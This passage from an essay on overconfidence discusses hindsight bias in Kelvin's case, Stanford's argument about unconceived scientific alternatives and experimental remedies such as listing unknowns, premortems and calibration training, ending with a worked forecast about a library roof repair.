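Nobody can do any of this for an accident that no one has imagined. For those accidents, the commission requires protections that should work whatever the cause, such as wide safety margins and several independent barriers between the fuel and the public. It also expects the company to monitor the plant after a change. The commission can reject a request on these grounds even if the calculated increase in risk is tiny. In effect, the regulators accept that the catch-all has some probability and decline to put a number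 on it. This is a sensible way to run a power station, but it works because engineers can add barriers, and historians and economic forecasters have no equivalent protection.

### Cases chosen in hindsight

People remember Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age because it was wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 confident scientific models fail, and that writers describe half of the failures but only 1% of the successes. Readers will hear of 25 failures and about 10 successes, and will think that confident models usually fail, although 95% of the 1,000 held up.

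In the 1850s Kelvin applied the same equation for the spread of heat to electrical signals in undersea cables, and predicted that the delay would grow with the square of a cable's length. Wildman Whitehouse, the electrician of the company laying the first Atlantic cable, disputed the theory and preferred his own experiments. The cable failed within weeks in 1858, after Whitehouse had applied very high voltages to it, and later cables worked on Kelvin's principles. Kelvin had trusted his mathematics over the judgment of a practical expert, but because he was right, the episode is rarely told as an example of overconfidence.

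Correct objections are also easier to recognize in hindsight. Kelvin's 1862 paper rejected several rival explanations of the Earth's heat, including two that he was right to dismiss. Siméon Denis Poisson had suggested that the solar system once passed through a hotter region of space. Kelvin showed that a passage recent enough to fit the measurements would have been recorded in human history, while an earlier one would have been hot enough to destroy life. Charles Lyell had proposed a cycle of chemical and electrical action that amounted to perpetual motion. Perry's 1895 letter was one more objection from someone less eminent than Kelvin, and it is much easier to see now that it deserved more serious consideration.

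How accurate a risk estimate looks also depends on when it is judged. The Reactor Safety Study looked badly wrong after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because its estimated rate implied only a 2% chance of a core melt in the United States by then. American reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years without another. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time is about 22%, so one is no longer surprising. However, the later record does not simply vindicate the study, because the industry changed its control rooms, training and equipment after the accident.

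Case histories can still show how an error happened. Kelvin's case alone is enough to establish that new data can narrow a range without bringing it closer to the truth. Estimating how often such errors happen requires a sample that was not chosen for its failures. Bailey's sample comes closest, because he selected quantities by how many usable measurements they had, whether or not those measurements agreed.

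### Unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford observes that scientists often accept a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Bas van Fraassen's "best of a bad lot" argument raised the possibility that they have not. Stanford argues from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors adopted, even though those theories fitted the evidence available earlier as well as the accepted one did. He infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position when they theorise about things remote from everyday experience.

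Stanford's main examples come from heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that a parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. August Weismann did consider this, but he assumed that the material divides up as an embryo grows, so that a muscle cell keeps only the instructions for muscle. It did not occur to him that every cell might keep all the instructions and use only some of them.

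Kelvin fits this pattern only in part. Fusion was an unconceived alternative in Stanford's sense, and Kelvin could not have found it by being more careful. But Perry had published the alternative of a convecting mantle and defended it with a calculation. For the age of the Earth, scientists' failure to listen to Perry mattered more than the limits of their imagination.

Some critics object that past science is a poor guide to present science. Ludwig Fahrbach points out that science has grown so fast that most of it has been done in recent decades, while the standard examples of failure come from long before. Michael Devitt adds that scientists now have better methods and instruments for finding alternative theories than Darwin had. Stanford replies that modern science may have become less imaginative, because peer review and competition for grants reward safe projects. Historians and sociologists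 could test both sides' claims about how well scientists search for alternatives, and the answer may well differ between fields.

Anjan Chakravartty instead replies that a new theory may keep the parts of the old one that made it successful, so an alternative nobody has conceived need not threaten everything scientists now believe. The old theory can be incomplete and still adequate for many questions, as Newtonian mechanics is for predicting eclipses. This reply helps less when the new theory changes the answer to the question someone asked, as convection did for the age of the Earth.

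P. D. Magnus doubts that a general argument can settle the matter either way. The record is mixed, and he thinks one has to look at the particular theory and the evidence for it. That seems right for setting a level of confidence. The failure rate of 19th-century theories of heredity is a poor estimate of the chance that an engineer has misjudged a bridge, though it might be a fair starting point for a young science with few experiments.

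The philosophers Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger showed in 2015 that, under plausible assumptions, failing to find an alternative to a theory is evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose there is an even chance that a serious alternative exists. If a search would find it 80% of the time but finds nothing, the chance falls to 17%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance is still 47%. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age stood for more than thirty years before Perry challenged it, but England and colleagues write in American Scientist that nobody had seriously examined his reasoning until 1895, so those years were very weak evidence for the estimate.

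## Trials of ways to make people notice what is missing

Trials of remedies give better evidence of whether people overlook gaps in their knowledge than quiz scores or famous mistakes like Kelvin's, which can't show this. If overlooking the gaps makes people overconfident, pointing them out should make people less sure, especially on subjects where they had been too sure.

### Listing unknowns

Walters and colleagues tested this in three studies. In the first, 134 students answered questions such as whether Andrew Jackson or Franklin Pierce was president first. For three of the questions, they also typed their reasons for feeling more or less confident, and later rated how much each reason concerned something they didn't know. One student argued that Jackson was among the best presidents and that the best ones came first. Another wrote that they knew too little about Jackson to say how early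 he was president.

Students who wrote more about unknowns were less overconfident, by 3.8 percentage points for each extra point on the seven-point rating. Two coders who did not know the hypothesis also judged how strongly the reasons favoured the chosen answer, but these ratings did not predict overconfidence. If people were overconfident because they dwelt on evidence for their own side, students with the most one-sided reasons should have been the most overconfident.

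Causation could also run the other way, since people who already feel unsure may be more likely to write "I don't know". The researchers describe a rating of 7 as completely unknown, but in their printed instructions to the students it means known. They presumably reversed the ratings before analysing them, though they don't mention it.

The other two studies could test for cause because they assigned people to different prompts at random. In the second, 254 people in Los Angeles answered eight questions with four options each, such as which of four countries has the highest life expectancy. Some answered without a prompt. Others first wrote down two reasons in favour of options they had rejected, a technique called "consider the alternative". The rest wrote down two missing facts that would have helped them choose, such as the state of the Greek economy.

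In the third study, 250 people answered ten questions without a prompt and then ten with one of the two prompts. The researchers drew these questions at random from nine subjects, so tricky questions could not explain the results.

| Group | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, no prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Second study, reasons for other answers | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
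| Second study, unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |
| Third study, before giving reasons for the other answer | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 |
| Third study, while giving them | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 |
| Third study, before listing unknowns | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 |
| Third study, while listing them | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 |

Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence by 8 points in the second study, but only 4.3 of those points came from lower confidence. The rest came from the group's higher score, which was probably luck, since writing down what you don't know shouldn't help you know more. The third study gives clearer evidence, because accuracy hardly changed and the whole 4.7-point reduction came from lower confidence. Everyone got their prompt in the second half, so practice could have reduced overconfidence, but this is unlikely because overconfidence barely fell among the people who argued for the other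 answer.

Listing unknowns lowered confidence more than considering the alternative did, but it has not been shown to reduce overconfidence more, although Walters and colleagues call it more effective in their abstract. In the second study, the two groups were about equally overconfident. In the third, their improvements differed, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six if the prompts worked equally well.

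A prompt that lowered everyone's confidence would help overconfident people and harm the rest. To check for this, the researchers used answers from people who never listed unknowns to divide the nine subjects by whether people were overconfident. On the four subjects where they were, including calories and atomic weights, listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points. On the other five, such as life expectancy and fuel economy, people were underconfident by 2.6 points before the prompt and 3.9 with it. The explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence is marginal, since chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two sets about 6% of the time.

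That marginal result matters because such prompts may work for another reason. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suggest in *Categorical Confidence* that successful remedies may have told people how to change their stated confidence without giving them a better sense of how much they know. Someone who has to write down two things she doesn't know may well take this as a hint to lower her confidence. But a hint should lower it on every subject, whereas noticing real gaps should lower it mainly where the gaps are important. A larger trial could show which happens.

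### What a prompt can bring to mind

A prompt can only remind people of what they already know to be relevant. It could remind the driver whose car will not start to check the headlamps, but it could not make them think of the immobiliser if they did not know about it. Walters and colleagues therefore expect their prompt to work only for people who know enough about a subject to recognise what they are missing. They did not test this. If they are right, the prompt will be least useful to the people whose models are poorest.

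Experts can also overlook unknowns they could have brought to mind. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, most American observers did not know why Saddam Hussein refused to cooperate with weapons inspectors. He might have been hiding weapons or wanted others to believe he had them. It later emerged that he feared a coup or a Shiite rebellion more than an American invasion, and had encouraged even his own generals to think he might have weapons. Officials could not have looked up his motives, but they could have listed them as unknown and been less sure what his behaviour meant.

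Walters and colleagues also wonder whether specific gaps affect people more than general ones. A football fan might realise that she doesn't know whether the quarterback is fit, or only that she doesn't understand how the two teams match up. She may be able to fill the specific gap. When the missing piece is a concept, though, people can name only a general gap. *The Psychologist* reports that Gehlbach and colleagues, after their experiment with half the arguments about a school merger, saw some wisdom in assuming that something relevant is always missing. The assumption is safe but doesn't help anyone decide how much to lower their confidence, because it is equally true of every question.

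### Arguing against one's own answer

The older prompt comes from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Reasons for Confidence* (1980). They thought people search their memories mainly for evidence that supports the answer they prefer. In their first experiment, people answered ten questions in the usual way and ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against both answers. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points. About two-thirds of the drop came from higher accuracy, but the rise in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

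The second experiment tested which reasons mattered. People chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Koriat and colleagues found that a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people think of those anyway. A contradicting reason reduced overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points. That reduction was not statistically significant, but a more detailed measure, which compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence, improved significantly. Contradicting reasons were also hard to write. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people asked for one because they wrote mostly supporting reasons.

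Writing one supporting and one contradicting reason did not clearly improve people's calibration. Their contradicting reasons often just qualified the supporting ones. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before choosing between them, and their calibration did not improve either.

These results fit both explanations of overconfidence. A person who has to write a contradicting reason may remember something she had overlooked, or may give some weight to something she had dismissed. One detail of the first experiment favours the second possibility. After people had written out all their reasons for both answers, their confidence in an answer still correlated strongly (0.66) with how strong they considered the first reason they had listed for it, and hardly at all with the strength of the reasons for the other answer. If they had simply not thought of the opposing evidence before,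 they should have used it once they had written it down.

This counts against the idea that people merely overlook what is missing, but less strongly than it seems to. People listed their reasons before choosing, so someone who found a strong reason for the other answer could switch to it. The reasons left on the side of the rejected answer were therefore probably the weaker ones, which would hide much of the influence such reasons have.

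### Spreading probability over every outcome

People who give a range for a river's length or a future temperature may never consider the values outside it. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) made people consider all the possible values. They divided these values into intervals and asked people to give each interval a probability, so that the total was 100%. They then calculated a 90% range from those probabilities.

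In one experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh predicted the temperature a month ahead. The ranges they gave directly were meant to contain the true temperature 90% of the time but did so 74% of the time, compared with 88% for the ranges worked out from their probabilities. The worked-out ranges were wider (32°F compared with 24°F) but no better centred. In another experiment, 334 people estimated the years in which American presidents were first elected, and the hit rates were 54% for direct ranges and 77% for worked-out ones. The method also seemed to change how people thought. Those who had used it for eight presidents gave ranges averaging 21 years for the next eight, compared with 16 years among people who had not yet used it.

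Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the form itself was widening the ranges. People given nine boxes may put a few per cent in each because they think the task calls for it, even if they consider most of the outcomes impossible. When people first ticked the outcomes they considered possible and then assigned probabilities, more than 60% gave some probability to outcomes they had not ticked.

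Hu and Simmons therefore measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In a typical study, American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some of them then spread probability over the possible scores, and finally everyone estimated the chance that their prediction was within five points of the result. On average the fans put this chance at 60.5%, but they were right 37.7% of the time. Spreading probability over the scores raised confidence by about 4 percentage points compared with only making a prediction.

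Across ten preregistered studies, the exercise usually raised confidence slightly and never significantly lowered it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Asking for second and third guesses also raised confidence, and asking how surprising each outcome would be had no effect. Ticking possible outcomes without assigning probabilities lowered one measure of confidence in one study but had no clear effect in two others. In a separate experiment, the researchers failed to reproduce the lasting effect on people's ranges.

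Most people gave high probabilities to outcomes close to their own prediction. One participant who had guessed 25%, for example, put most of the probability between 21% and 40%. Seeing how little probability they had given the other outcomes seems to have reassured people that their prediction was right. Some became less confident, and many of them said the exercise had made them notice outcomes they had not considered.

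So showing people outcomes they already knew about does not help much. A football fan knows that a team might score 6 points or 43. Her model may lack a reason for such a score, like an injured quarterback or a snowstorm, and a row of boxes doesn't supply one. The full fault tree for the car that would not start listed causes, which may be why it changed people's estimates so much more. Nobody has directly compared listing outcomes with listing causes. The participants in Hu and Simmons's studies were not experts, and the effect shrank as people made more predictions, so the exercise may work differently for professionals who use it every week.

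### Imagining that a plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. This makes it easier for junior members to mention problems, because finding problems is the task.

Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989) found that people explained an event differently, and at greater length, when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. Whether they imagined it in the past or the future mattered much less. Telling people that a plan has failed may therefore work because it stops them from arguing about whether it will fail.

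Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked students to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic on a university campus. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways, such as by listing its pros and cons. But nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell whether the lower confidence was more accurate. Someone who imagines failure vividly could end up too pessimistic. A better test would use real projects and compare each team's confidence with how often its projects succeeded.

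### Training and feedback

Feedback can correct people's confidence without showing them what they are missing. Koriat and colleagues describe a programme in which people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and saw after each session how well calibrated they had been. Their overconfidence fell from 6.3 to 2.0 points. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It did not carry over to questions with different content, so people had apparently learned only to report lower confidence on one kind of quiz.

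Shorter programmes have modestly improved real forecasts. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, reports a study of 153 business students who made 52 predictions about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more demanding version of the training slightly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. The researchers call the study exploratory.

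The largest trial was part of the Good Judgment Project. The organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training in probability, common biases and how to start from the frequency of similar events. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that over four years the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than untrained forecasters' scores. Moore, Swift and colleagues reported that volunteers were overconfident by only about 3 points overall, and by about 1 point if they were trained and worked in teams.

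The trial shows that training can help people forecast events that matter, and that the benefit can last. But it tested several things together, so it can't show whether people improved because they noticed gaps in their models, learned how often similar events happen, or moved their probabilities towards 50%. Teams could help with unknowns that no prompt would bring to mind, because a teammate can name one. Teammates also share news and check each other's arithmetic.

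The research behind *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, published in 2025, tested an even shorter remedy. ScienceBlog reports that some national security officials spent about two minutes looking at graphs of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their answers were then significantly more accurate than those of officials who had not seen the graphs. The warning given to students in Konstanz had not worked, perhaps because it was general and gave them no figures for people like themselves.

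The improvement was measurable and took only two minutes. But the graphs showed officials which way to move their numbers and contained no information about Boko Haram or defence budgets, so we can learn little from their success about why the officials had been overconfident.

### A worked procedure

A forecaster can combine these methods with the formula for averaging a model's answer and a fallback probability. Suppose Nadia, who manages a town library, wants to know whether builders will finish repairing its roof by 1 September.

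1. *State the model's answer.* Nadia works from the builders' schedule. Allowing for ordinary delays, she thinks there is an 80% chance that they will finish on time.

2. *List what the model omits.* She doesn't know whether the tiles have arrived or whether the builders have another job in August. She telephones and learns that the tiles are on site and that August is free, which raises the model's answer to 85%. She also asks a surveyor what she has forgotten. He asks whether anyone has checked the roof for bats, which the law protects and which can stop work for months. Nadia would never have thought of bats. Somebody checks, and there are none.

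3. *Estimate the chance that the model applies, and set a fallback probability.* There may be other problems that neither of them has imagined, so she looks at the town's last ten building jobs. Six broadly followed their schedules. Of the four that did not, one still finished on time. She therefore gives the schedule a 60% chance of applying and uses a fallback of 25%.

4. *Combine them.* Her confidence should be 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 25%, or 61%.

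5. *Record the forecast.* She writes down all the figures, the date and what will count as finished, so that she can score the forecast in September.

The fallback in the third step has to describe cases in which the model failed. Suppose six of the ten jobs finished on time, five of which kept to their schedules and one of which did not. If Nadia used that overall rate of 60% as her fallback, she would get 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 60%, or 75%. This is too high because it double-counts the jobs that kept to their schedules.

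Ten jobs are also a small sample. If the chance that the schedule applies ranged from 40 to 80%, her answer would range from 49 to 73%. Her answer of 61% is very close to the plain record of six in ten. When somebody has a good record of similar cases, the record alone may do nearly as well as the whole procedure. The procedure is more useful when the record has few cases or the new case differs from the old ones in ways the model can account for.

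Some of the steps have better support than others. Walters and colleagues tested listing unknowns, but they used quiz questions and their participants could not ask anyone for the answer. The Good Judgment Project tested scoring and the use of similar cases as parts of a larger package. The averaging in the fourth step follows from the axioms of probability, so it needs no trial. Nobody appears to have tested whether people can estimate the chance that their model applies, or the fallback, accurately enough to improve on their first answer.

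Nadia can test this by keeping both figures for every job. Suppose her model usually gives about 85% and the procedure about 61%. The lower figure will get a better Brier score if fewer than 73% of the jobs finish on time, and the higher one will otherwise. In 20 jobs, she should expect about 12 to finish on time if the procedure is right and about 17 if the model is right. That difference is large enough to show up in most sets of 20 jobs.
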